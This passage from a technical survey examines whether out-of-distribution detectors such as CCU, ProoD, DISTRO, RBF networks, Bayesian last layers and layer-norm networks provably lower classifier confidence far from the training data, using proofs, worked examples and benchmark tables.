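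The next table shows the same pattern over whole test sets for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUC on unaltered OOD inputs, then the AUC after the attack.

| OOD inputs | Plain | Outlier exposure | ACET | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3 → 13.0 | 92.4 → 11.0 | 90.7 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 23.3 |
| House numbers | 87.7 → 10.6 | 97.6 → 3.7 | 96.6 → 88.0 | 97.1 → 14.8 |
| Classrooms | 88.9 → 13.6 | 98.9 → 20.0 | 98.3 → 91.2 | 99.3 → 38.2 |
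| Uniform noise | 90.8 → 56.4 | 98.7 → 75.7 | 99.7 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

Under attack, CCU does slightly better than outlier exposure on pictures, but its AUCs are far below 50%, so it is no use as a detector for them. The attack has no effect on CCU when the inputs are noise. With handwritten digits as the in-distribution data and an attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.3, CCU's AUC on letters falls from 92.9% to 3.1%, below the plain network's 31.4%.

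### Why the certificate doesn't carry over

The ball certificate can in principle cover these attacks. If a ball around a picture is large enough to contain every permitted change, its cap applies to all of them. For changes of at most r in each of D pixel values, the ball needs a radius of r√D divided by the smallest standard deviation that CCU's distance allows. (The appendix to Bitterwolf and colleagues expresses this through the largest eigenvalue of C, but the inequality needs the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of C.)

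In the simplified model, the radius for r = 0.01 is about 67 widths. An input has to be about 228 widths from the centre before the guarantee covers a ball that large around it. Most CIFAR-100 images should lie about 55 widths out, like the training images, and the guarantee covers no ball around them.

Noise at 347 widths would qualify in this model, but the trained models did worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that even for uniform noise, the certified caps exceeded the confidence on every in-distribution test image, so the guaranteed AUC was zero on every dataset. They attribute this to the mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance. For images close to the in-distribution, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, they say that CCU's bounds don't hold.

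The caveat is reasonable, since CCU's guarantee for noise holds under the distance it uses. But an attacker won't keep changes within a region defined by the developer's covariance matrix, and a per-pixel limit is at least a simple way to describe changes people won't notice.

### Tests by other groups

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, independently reached similar results with a different network and six OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the average AUC was 98.92% for CCU, 98.82% for outlier exposure and 91.79% for the plain network. Under attack, CCU fell to 0.35% and outlier exposure to 0.34%. With CIFAR-100, CCU scored higher than outlier exposure on unaltered images, at 90.95% compared with 88.05%.

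They also ran a test without an optimiser, which is closer to what might happen by accident. For each OOD picture they made 75 corrupted copies, using 15 common kinds of damage at five strengths, and kept the one that looked most like in-distribution data to the detector. CCU's AUC was 89.38% for CIFAR-10 and 48.34% for CIFAR-100, against 90.66% and 45.01% for outlier exposure. Picking the worst of 75 copies is harsh, but ordinary damage was enough to make both methods no better than chance on CIFAR-100.

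Across the three papers, the difference between CCU and outlier exposure on unaltered images is small and does not consistently favor either method. Meinke and colleagues left CCU out of their comparison because earlier work had found that it improved on outlier exposure only for inputs very far from the in-distribution, such as uniform noise.

Better training outliers seem to help more than the mixtures do. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) introduces a method that picks outliers close to the boundary between in- and out-distribution. It reports that this method significantly outperforms those that draw their outliers at random, among which it includes CCU, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The method offers no guarantee far from the data.

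There seems to be no evaluation of CCU from 2025 or 2026. All the detailed results above come from images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and mostly from models trained with the now withdrawn Tiny Images dataset. It is an open question how well CCU would work on larger photographs, where the mixtures would have to model many more dimensions.

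## How can confidence be made to fall without a density model?

CCU uses only the ratio of its two density models, and Gaussian mixtures estimate that ratio poorly for photographs. In provably robust detection (ProoD), Meinke and colleagues replace both mixtures with one small neural network that estimates the ratio directly. They force the weights of its last layer to be negative, which guarantees that confidence approaches 1/M along any ray on which the network's last hidden layer keeps growing. Unlike CCU's theorem, theirs doesn't state how far from the data confidence becomes low. But the small network also gives certified upper bounds on confidence around ordinary pictures, which CCU does not.

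### One network in place of two densities

ProoD's output has the same form as CCU's:

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \frac{1}{M}\big(1 - p(i|x)\big)$$

Here p(y|x,i) is the softmax output of the main classifier, which can be any network. The factor p(i|x), the estimated probability that x comes from the in-distribution, takes the place of the weight w in the CCU formula. A second network, the discriminator, computes it from a single output g(x), the score:

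$$p(i|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

A score of 0 gives the main classifier's prediction half the weight, a score of 3 gives it 95%, and a score of −3 gives it 5%. CCU's weight is r/(r + λ), where r is the density ratio. The two weights are equal when the score g is log(r/λ), which is the logarithm of the density ratio shifted by a constant for the prior.

Ordinary training of a two-way classifier leads to this score. The loss is log(1 + e^(−g)) on an in-distribution image and log(1 + e^g) on an outlier, with equal weight for the two collections. At an input x, the expected loss is

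$$p(x|i)\,\log\big(1+e^{-g}\big) + p(x|o)\,\log\big(1+e^{g}\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to g is zero when $e^g = p(x|i)/p(x|o)$, which is CCU's density ratio with λ = 1. The discriminator only has to tell two collections of photographs apart, which is much easier for a neural network than estimating how likely any particular photograph is.

In ProoD, Meinke and colleagues make one change to this loss, replacing each outlier's score with an upper bound on the score over all images within 0.01 of it per pixel value. The discriminator therefore learns a ratio that is too low for any image that could be a slightly altered outlier.

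The cap on confidence is the same as CCU's, with p(i|x) as the weight. With ten classes, keeping confidence within 10% of uniform again requires a ratio of at most 1/89, or a score of at most about −4.5. The score must be at most about −6.9 with a hundred classes and −9.2 with a thousand.

### Why the score falls along a ray

Write $h_j(x)$ for the outputs of the discriminator's last hidden layer, which has 128 units. The score is

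$$g(x) = b - \sum_j a_j\,h_j(x), \qquad a_j > 0$$

Storing each weight −a_j as minus an exponential keeps it negative throughout training. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, the sum can only lower the score, so g(x) can't exceed b for any input. An image scores b only if all 128 units are off. Training therefore tends to switch the units off for in-distribution images and on for outliers.

The limit guarantee follows in four steps:

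1. By the argument behind the ReLU theorem, the point βx eventually stays in one region as β grows. There the last hidden layer is a straight line in β, $h(\beta x) = \beta Ux + d$, where U is a matrix with one row per hidden unit and d is a constant vector.
2. No entry of Ux is negative, because a negative slope would eventually push a ReLU output below zero.
3. If Ux ≠ 0, at least one entry is positive, so $s = \sum_j a_j (Ux)_j$ is positive too.
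4. The score along the ray is −sβ plus a constant, which falls without bound. So p(i|βx) goes to 0 and every class probability goes to 1/M.

This does not depend on the main classifier, which may approach full certainty along the same ray. The confidence's excess over 1/M shrinks like $e^{-s\beta}$, which is exponential but slower than CCU's Gaussian decline.

Step 2 needs a plain ReLU in the last hidden layer because a leaky ReLU lets small negative values through, and a negative output times a negative weight raises the score. The preprint of *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) states the theorem without this restriction, and the published version adds it.

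The running one-dimensional example has logits x and −x and training data between −1 and 1. Suppose the discriminator has b = 3 and two hidden units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), each with a weight of −2. Its score is 3 inside the training range and falls by 2 per unit of distance outside it. The last column shows what happens to the left of 0 if the discriminator has only the first unit.

| Distance of x from 0 | Plain network | ProoD, two units | ProoD, one unit, x negative |
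|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 (edge of the training data) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.503 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.5000002 | 0.976 |

With one unit, the hidden layer is zero everywhere on the left, so Ux = 0 and the score stays at its maximum of 3. Confidence there levels off at 0.976 instead of falling to 0.5.

### How much the condition leaves open

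The theorem doesn't prove that predictions converge to uniform in most directions, though Meinke and colleagues write that it ensures this. They call the condition Ux ≠ 0 unrestrictive because it held in every case they tested. But the exceptional directions can fill a whole cone, as the left half-line does in the example, because a layer whose units are all off stays off over an entire region. In the ReLU theorem, the exceptional directions have zero volume.

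This happens in trained networks. The preprint also examines GOOD, a classifier that Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein trained to have certifiably low confidence around outliers. In every outer region examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, so its output was constant. GOOD's confidence stays low there because that constant output happens to be nearly uniform. In ProoD's discriminator, the same behaviour would fix the score at b, its highest possible value.

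One forward pass is enough to check the condition in any single direction. Far out along a ray, the constants that the hidden layers add become negligible next to the terms that grow with β, so Ux is the last hidden layer's output at x when all those constants are set to zero. Computing this output shows whether the guarantee holds in that direction and how fast the score falls.

Checking all directions would give more than the theorem promises. Let s(u) be the rate at which the score falls in direction u, where u has length 1. Removing the constants changes the last hidden layer by a bounded amount whatever the input, so at distance R from the origin the score is at most b + C − R·s(u) for some fixed C. If s(u) had a smallest value $s_{min}$ above zero, then with ten classes confidence would be at most 0.11 everywhere beyond

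$$R = \frac{b + C + 4.5}{s_{min}}$$

That would be a distance guarantee, so the missing distance and the condition on Ux are the same gap. Closing it means finding the minimum of s(u) over all directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An optimiser that searches for bad directions can only give an upper bound on that minimum.

Meinke and colleagues mention the simpler option of multiplying p(i|x) by a factor that decays with distance from the training data, but they preferred not to enforce the decay explicitly. Such a factor would work, though it would bring back CCU's problem of choosing a distance that suits photographs.

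### Following rays and looking for bad ones

The preprint tracks each model's confidence along ten fixed directions outward from the centre of the pixel range. Mean confidence rose towards 1 for the plain network, outlier exposure and ACET, and fell to that of a uniform prediction for ProoD and GOOD. But ten directions is a very small sample. If a quarter of all directions broke the condition, ten random directions would include none of them about 6% of the time.

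Searching for directions in which a detector stays confident in an ordinary class is a harder test. Meinke and colleagues first ran this search on ATOM, Chen and colleagues' detector with a reject class. In most directions, ATOM's confidence in the reject class keeps growing. The search started from random points on a sphere of radius 100, moved each in the direction that favoured an ordinary class over the reject class, then repeated this at radius 1,000. It found directions in which ATOM becomes arbitrarily confident in an ordinary class, so a reject class does not guarantee low confidence in the ordinary classes far from the data.

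For ProoD, the search raised the score itself, with 20,000 steps at radius 100 and 20,000 more at radius 1,000. Meinke and colleagues then scaled up 100 of the resulting directions, and the highest p(i|x) among them fell to 0. Longer searches with other schedules, up to 50,000 steps, also found no exception.

This is fairly good evidence, because the score is highest in any cone where the hidden layer is off, so climbing the score leads towards such a cone. The search can still get stuck on a lower peak, and 100 directions cover little of a 3,072-dimensional sphere.

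Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, ran a smaller independent check by multiplying one in-distribution image by increasingly large numbers. The confidence of the standard methods dipped briefly and then rose, while ProoD's converged to 1/M. They add that this convergence does not necessarily improve detection, since inputs normally lie in a fixed range.

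### Noise inside the pixel range

ProoD's results on noise support that remark. Uniform noise is about as unlike a photograph as a valid image can be, yet when Meinke and colleagues used the discriminator's score alone to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise, the AUC was 53.8%, close to guessing. For CIFAR-100 it was 40.9%, so noise usually scored higher than a real test image. On smoothed noise, the CIFAR-100 AUC was only 29.6%.

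The joint classifier still separates uniform noise from both datasets almost perfectly, with AUCs of 99.9% and 99.7%, because its main classifier is itself trained with outlier exposure. Under attack, the proven minimum AUC for CIFAR-10 against uniform noise is only 35.0%.

Neither of the discriminator's training sets contains noise, so the loss doesn't determine its score on noise. The negative weights take effect only when some hidden units are large, which may happen far outside the range of valid pixel values. CCU, by contrast, gives its strongest certificates on noise. The preprint calls the discriminator's weakness on noise fairly minor, because simple statistics can tell noise from photographs. That is true of uniform noise, but a developer can't write a separate test for every kind of strange input.

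### A certified cap around each picture

The discriminator also has a ball certificate for real pictures, which limits confidence under every change of at most 0.01 per pixel value. Meinke and colleagues compute it by interval bound propagation: they replace each pixel value with the range it could take, then work out the range of each unit layer by layer, ending with an upper limit on the score and so on confidence. They use these limits to calculate a guaranteed AUC, and no attack that stays within 0.01 can push the AUC lower. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the guaranteed AUC is 46.1%, and their strongest attack lowered the AUC to 46.8%. With the datasets swapped, the figures are 17.3% and 17.4%. Outlier exposure has no guarantee, and the attack cut its AUC to 0.9% and 0.2% in the same two settings. ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.99%, against 94.91%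 for outlier exposure.

On ordinary pictures, ProoD has an AUC of 89.8%, close to outlier exposure's 91.1%. Its AUC of 46.1% applies when an attacker has altered every OOD picture in the worst possible way and left the in-distribution ones alone. ProoD is far better than outlier exposure against such an attacker, but 46.1% is still below the 50% that a detector would get by scoring pictures at random. The guarantee is therefore not enough to rely on if attacks are common. If an attacker alters only a small share of the OOD pictures, the overall AUC stays close to 89.8%.

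The discriminator alone has a higher guaranteed AUC, 57.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but its AUC on ordinary pictures is only 62.9%. Combining the two networks raises the AUC on ordinary pictures by 27 points and lowers the guaranteed AUC by 11. Part of this drop occurs because the cap is computed as if the main classifier were certain about every OOD picture, while its real uncertainty about some CIFAR-10 images lowers their confidence.

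ProoD guarantees almost nothing at a practical threshold. If a developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, ProoD wrongly accepts 48.0% of unmodified CIFAR-100 images, against 52.2% for outlier exposure. Under attack, the certified limit on that share is 99.9%, and it is 100% for the other OOD datasets in that test.

The guarantees are better on Restricted ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in nine groups of animals. The guaranteed AUC is 57.5% against flowers, 65.7% against cars and 67.4% against aircraft. Accuracy is 97.25%, compared with 97.10% for outlier exposure. The larger images didn't make certification harder, perhaps because telling animals from vehicles takes less fine detail than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. A larger discriminator doesn't seem to help, since Meinke and colleagues found no relation between size and guaranteed AUC in a test of ten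 designs with five to eight layers.

### The bias shift as a prior

The constant Δ that Meinke and colleagues add to the score has the same role as λ in CCU. Adding it amounts to assuming $e^\Delta$ ordinary inputs for every foreign one. This interpretation is exact only if the discriminator estimates the density ratio perfectly. Since the discriminator learns a pessimistic ratio, part of Δ probably corrects for that.

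Meinke and colleagues trained a main classifier for each whole number from 0 to 6, always with the same discriminator. Among the classifiers that beat outlier exposure on the training outliers, they kept the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none beat it, they kept the one with the highest ordinary AUC. The last column gives the score the discriminator must reach before the shift for confidence to be within 10% of uniform.

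| In-distribution | Δ | Ordinary inputs assumed per foreign one | Score needed before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 20 | −7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 148 | −11.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 4 | 55 | −8.4 |

A larger Δ constrains the main classifier less on ordinary images but weakens every cap. The guarantee in the limit holds for any fixed Δ, because a score that falls without bound still does so after adding a constant, though the effect appears only farther from the data. Meinke and colleagues don't train Δ, because training would keep increasing it to raise confidence on in-distribution images, and the result would be an ordinary outlier exposure classifier without guarantees.

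### Training the two networks separately

The discriminator always trains first and on its own, because certified training needs a much longer schedule than ordinary training. On CIFAR it takes 1,000 passes through the data and about 16 hours, compared with a little over 4 hours for the main classifier.

The developer can then train the main classifier in two ways. In what Meinke and colleagues call semi-joint training, the discriminator stays fixed and the outlier exposure loss applies to the combined output. In separate training, the developer puts a classifier already trained with outlier exposure into the formula. The next table compares the AUC on ordinary pictures and the guaranteed AUC, both in percent. The CIFAR versions used Tiny Images as outliers, and the Restricted ImageNet versions used ImageNet training photographs from outside that set.

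| In-distribution | OOD inputs | Separate: ordinary, guaranteed | Semi-joint: ordinary, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 96.2, 28.5 | 96.0, 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.8, 17.8 | 80.5, 23.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9, 50.1 | 96.9, 57.5 |

Semi-joint training gives better guarantees, probably because the fixed discriminator shrinks the output on training images and the loss then trains the main classifier to be more confident on them. This widens the confidence gap between them and the OOD images, whose confidence is capped. On CIFAR-100, semi-joint training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by more than three points.

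If the discriminator is trained separately, a developer can add it to a classifier already in use without changing any predicted class, because the formula preserves the order of the classes. The combination has the limit guarantee if the condition on Ux holds. Meinke and colleagues also added a discriminator to a CIFAR-10 classifier that someone else had trained to resist attacks on in-distribution images. OOD detection improved or stayed the same, with and without attack, except for a drop of 0.1 points on one dataset.

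### Adding a denoiser

Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that ProoD needs a suitable collection of outliers and that its certificates cover only small changes to each pixel value. They also acknowledge that it does not protect in-distribution images, so a slightly altered photograph of a cat can still get the wrong label.

Franco and colleagues address that last weakness with DISTRO, which keeps ProoD's discriminator but gives the main classifier a denoised copy of the image. To make this copy, DISTRO adds random noise to the image, and a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans it in one step. The discriminator still gets the original image, so ProoD's cap on confidence and its limit guarantee carry over unchanged. *Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates this kind of denoising on other tasks as well as classification.

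Franco and colleagues measured 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2/255, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. The next table shows their OOD results as AUCs in percent, averaged over several datasets, under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 0.01.

| In-distribution | Method | Ordinary inputs | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
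| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 90.9 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 90.9 | 62.8 | 37.5 |

DISTRO's gains are all in AUC under attack, which depends on how good the attack is. Franco and colleagues note that the random noise makes standard attacks much less effective, so a better attack might erase part of the difference. The gains also shrank when they retrained all methods with the same network design and a smaller set of outliers. DISTRO's AUC under attack was then 71.7% compared with ProoD's 64.6% on CIFAR-10, and 51.9% compared with 49.2% on CIFAR-100. Its guaranteed AUC was lower than ProoD's, at 59.9% versus 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% versus 37.7% on CIFAR-100.

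The same paper proposes another certificate, which needs no discriminator. It averages a classifier's output over random noise of standard deviation σ. If the averaged confidence p at an input exceeds one half, then within a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ the confidence is at most

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof is sound, but the cap is above 1, and so empty, once p exceeds about 0.66.

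The guaranteed AUCs that Franco and colleagues derive from this cap, such as 89.0% for DISTRO on CIFAR-10, are not guarantees in ProoD's sense. Inputs with p ≤ 1/2 score 0, so an OOD image without a certificate counts as safely detected. Every other input, in-distribution or not, gets the cap as its score. Since the cap rises with p, this ranks those inputs by their averaged confidence before any attack.

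## Which other constructions make confidence fall, and to what value?

The confidence of radial-basis-function networks, and of Bayesian networks with infinitely many extra units, also provably approaches 1/M far from the data. Only the proof for radial-basis-function networks states how far from the data confidence gets close to 1/M. Making only the last layer Bayesian keeps the limit below 1, but the limit can still be higher than the network's confidence on its training data. Layer normalisation, which many current networks use, keeps the logits finite but does not make confidence low.

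### Bumps around the training data

In open-set recognition, a classifier must label inputs from known classes and mark everything else "unknown". In 2014, Scheirer and colleagues proposed requiring a class's probability to decrease as an input moves from known examples toward empty space. They call this compact abating probability.

The simplest way to get low confidence far from the training data is to give each class a score made of bumps around its training examples. If each class's score is at most $e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$ from that class's nearest example, a classifier that answers "unknown" whenever every score is below 0.05 will reject every input more than 1.73 from all the examples. This guarantee requires no outliers and no second distribution.

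The limit here is 0 for each class, rather than 1/M, because the scores don't have to add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 destroys the guarantee. For example, suppose there is one training example at 1 for the first class and one at −1 for the second, with scores $e^{-(x-1)^2}$ and $e^{-(x+1)^2}$. As $x$ increases past 1, both scores approach 0, but the second does so much faster, so the first class's share of the total approaches 1.

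A radial-basis-function network uses the same bumps in its logits instead. In the example, one logit is the difference between the two bumps, and the other is the negative of that difference. As the bumps vanish, both logits approach zero, so the softmax probability of each class approaches 1/2.

| x | Score of the first class | Its share after rescaling | Confidence with the bumps in the logits |
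|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.9997 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.999994 | 0.509 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.999999998 | 0.50000006 |

The proof by Hein and colleagues has three steps. In it, γ sets how narrow the bumps are, r is the distance to the nearest training point, and A is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients.

1. No bump is higher at the input than the one around the nearest training point, so the gap between any two logits is at most $g = A e^{-\gamma r^2}$.
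2. Each class probability is one over a sum of M exponentials of logit gaps, so it lies between $e^{-g}/M$ and $e^{g}/M$.
3. If r is large enough that g ≤ log(1 + Mε), the upper limit is 1/M + ε. The lower limit is 1/(M(1 + Mε)), which is at least 1/M − ε.

The algebra is correct, and the bound isn't very loose in small cases. In the example, A = 4 and γ = 1, so the theorem guarantees that confidence is at most 0.55 at distances of 1.93 or more beyond the outer training point. Confidence actually falls to 0.55 at a distance of 1.52.

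The theorem assumes training with cross-entropy, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. It does require that the logits have no constant terms. If a constant $b_k$ is added to each class's logit, the probabilities far from the data approach the softmax of those constants. A two-class network trained on data with 90% of the examples in one class could learn constants that differ by log 9, and its confidence would then approach 0.9 everywhere far from the data.

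Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for neural networks "a very important open problem". CCU's distance theorem proves one for a construction that leaves the network unchanged and adds the bumps outside it. The constructions below change the network's weights or layers instead.

### Uncertain weights in the last layer

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of the single set that ordinary training produces. It averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi and colleagues analyse two-class classification with the version that needs the least computation, which fixes every layer except the last and gives the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

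Let φ(x) be the output of the last hidden layer. The single logit then has mean $\mu^\top\varphi$ and variance $\varphi^\top\Sigma\varphi$. A standard approximation to the average gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$, where

$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top\varphi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\varphi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(x)}}$$

The denominator reduces the logit where the weights leave it uncertain. Far out along a ray, φ grows in a straight line, so the numerator grows in proportion to the distance. The variance grows with its square, and after the square root the denominator also grows in proportion to the distance. The ratio settles at a constant, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that

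$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}|z(\alpha x)| \le \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. A similar theorem covers distributions over all the weights, after a linear approximation of how the output depends on them. Neither theorem states a distance, and neither needs more than a finite network with ReLU units.

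In the running one-dimensional example, the two logits x and −x differ by 2x, so they are equivalent to a single logit with weight 2. If that weight has a variance of 1, z approaches 3.19 and confidence approaches 0.96. Exact averaging, without the approximation, gives a similar limit of 0.977, which is the probability that a weight drawn from the distribution is positive. Far from the data, each sampled network gives one class a probability near 1, so the average for a class is close to the fraction of networks that favor it, as in an ensemble.

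A limit of 0.96 is better than 1, but it doesn't help detect outliers here because confidence at the edge of the training data is only 0.84. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is normally higher than confidence closer to the data in networks without constant terms. Beyond some point on every ray, |z| keeps rising toward its limit, so confidence never exceeds its own limit.

Their cap also holds much more widely than they state. The inequality behind it is valid for any φ, so it limits confidence at every input, including the training images. A covariance large enough to cap confidence at 0.55 far from the training data would also cap it at 0.55 on ordinary data. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that confidence is lower far from the training data than near it. Any such difference in practice comes from the actual limit along a ray, which may be well below the cap.

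Kristiadi and colleagues set the spread of the weights after training, using the Laplace approximation, which computes Σ from the curvature of the training loss and a prior variance that the developer chooses. They prove that a larger prior variance lowers confidence at every input, down to a floor. In their experiments, they choose the variance to keep confidence high on validation images and low on uniform noise, so they do use a simple kind of outlier.

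For each of four image datasets, a network was trained on the two classes that are hardest to tell apart, then tested on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. The table gives mean confidence in percent.

| Dataset | Plain: ordinary images | Plain: scaled noise | Bayesian last layer: ordinary images | Bayesian last layer: scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 67.5 |
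| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 76.4 | 50.6 |
| House numbers | 99.4 | 98.8 | 80.7 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 53.5 |

On three of the datasets the limit is close to the uniform value of 50%, well below any bound the theorem guarantees. But confidence on ordinary images also fell by 19 to 28 percentage points.

The theorems don't cover more than two classes. In experiments with all the classes and noise scaled up by 2,000, mean confidence was 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100. For the handwritten digits it was 99.9%, and the AUC for telling the noise from ordinary digits was 9.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well on far-away noise, but this one did not on the digits. A distribution over all the layers lowered the digits network's confidence to 55.6%, but it took 21.5 seconds to label the test set, compared with 0.9 for the last-layer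 version and 0.4 for the plain network.

### Adding infinitely many features

The limit stays above 1/M because a finite network has only finitely many bends along the ray. Beyond the last bend, every sampled network is linear, so the spread of the logit grows only as fast as its mean. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add infinitely many ReLU units, so that new ones keep switching on as the input moves outward.

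In one dimension, place units at regular intervals, with the unit at position c computing max(0, x − c), and give each an independent random weight with mean zero. As the spacing shrinks to zero, with the weights' variance shrinking in proportion, the variance of the sum at x > 0 becomes

$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

A mirror-image set of units covers negative x. For D inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues average this over all of them. The result is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with mean zero and almost no variance near the origin. They centre and scale the data to lie near the origin, then add an independent draw from the process to each class's logit. This leaves each logit's mean unchanged, so the method can extend an already trained Bayesian network.

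The mean logit grows in proportion to the distance α, but the total variance now grows as α³, so the ratio z shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and confidence goes to 1/M. Their Theorem 4 proves this for any number of classes and every nonzero input, without the exceptional directions in the ReLU and ProoD theorems. The theorem assumes the linear approximation of the network and the same kind of approximation to the average as before.

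The conclusion doesn't depend on the approximate average. Far from the training data, the added noise is much larger than everything else in the logits and has the same distribution for every class, so each class is equally likely to have the highest logit. But a computer averages over a finite number of samples. With 100 samples and ten classes, the class that most often has the highest logit does so in about 15 samples on average, so confidence settles near 0.15 instead of 0.1.

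The table adds the infinite features to the one-dimensional example, with σ² = 1.

| x | Bayesian last layer | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 (edge of the training data) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Limit | 0.96 | 0.5 |

Confidence rises beyond the training data before it falls, and returns to its value at the edge of the data only at about x = 8.5. It doesn't reach 0.55 until x = 756. With σ² = 100, it reaches 0.55 at x = 7.6, but confidence at the edge of the training data drops to 0.63. This decline is far slower than CCU's or ProoD's.

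The paper states no distance, but for two classes one follows from its formulas. Suppose the mean logit is zero at the origin and at most L times the distance elsewhere. For a given distance, the added variance is smallest when all D inputs are equally large, and confidence is then at most (1 + ε)/2 beyond

$$R = \frac{24\,D^{3/2}L^2}{\pi\sigma^2 t^2}, \qquad t = \log\frac{1+\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

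For D = 1 and L = 2 this gives 759, close to the 756 in the example. For a small colour photograph with D = 3,072, L = 1 and σ² = 1, it gives about 32 million for a cap of 0.55, in units where the training images lie within about 1 of the origin. This is a worst case, but no valid image is nearly that far out.

Kristiadi and colleagues deal with this by adding infinite features to the hidden layers too, because an image close to the data in pixels may be far from it in the network's internal representation. They tune one σ² per layer on 2,000 images held out from the test set, optionally with smoothed noise as outliers.

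In the scaling test, confidence fell to the uniform level when test images were scaled up by a small factor, and it changed little on the original images. The network with only a Bayesian last layer never quite reached the uniform level. The next table gives the percentage of OOD images that each method accepts at a threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution images, averaged over five OOD datasets.

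| In-distribution | Plain | Bayesian last layer | Infinite features, no outliers | Infinite features, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2 | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| House numbers | 17.8 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 |

These gains come from the hidden-layer features and the tuning, so they aren't evidence for the theorem. Tuning with noise also made confidence on ordinary images match accuracy slightly less well. The paper attributes this to using one σ² per layer, which can't produce a high variance on outliers and a low one on nearby training images.

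### Why a layer norm stops the logits from growing

A layer norm takes the outputs of one layer for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In a ReLU network, the outputs of an earlier layer eventually follow a straight line αw + b along a ray, where w and b are vectors with one entry per unit. Normalising gives

$$\frac{\alpha(w-\bar w) + (b - \bar b)}{\mathrm{std}(\alpha w+b)} \;\to\; \frac{w-\bar w}{\mathrm{std}(w)}$$

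where a bar marks the mean over the units. The factor α appears above and below the line and cancels. (If all entries of w are equal, the subtraction removes them and the result is still finite.) The later layers therefore receive an input that stops changing, and the logits settle at finite values. The predicted probabilities do too.

This argument does not guarantee that the final values are equal across classes. Layer norm software usually adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a constant of 1, a layer norm turns the hidden pair (x, −x) in the one-dimensional example into $\pm x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$. Using these values as logits gives a gap of $2x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, the same form as the Bayesian z above. Confidence rises from 0.80 at the edge of the training data to a limit of 0.88. If training multiplies the output weights by five, the limit is 0.99995.

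A general bound on the logits also allows high confidence. The normalised outputs of n units form a vector of length at most √n. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to √128 = 11.3 in a layer of 128 units, and a two-class classifier can reach a confidence of 0.99999. Smaller weights would lower this limit, but they would lower it on the training images too.

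### What the layer-norm theorem proves

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) reach a related result in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* by studying training. Their theorem covers fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width, with one numerical output, trained to convergence with squared error. The trained output of these networks, averaged over random starting weights, is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture.

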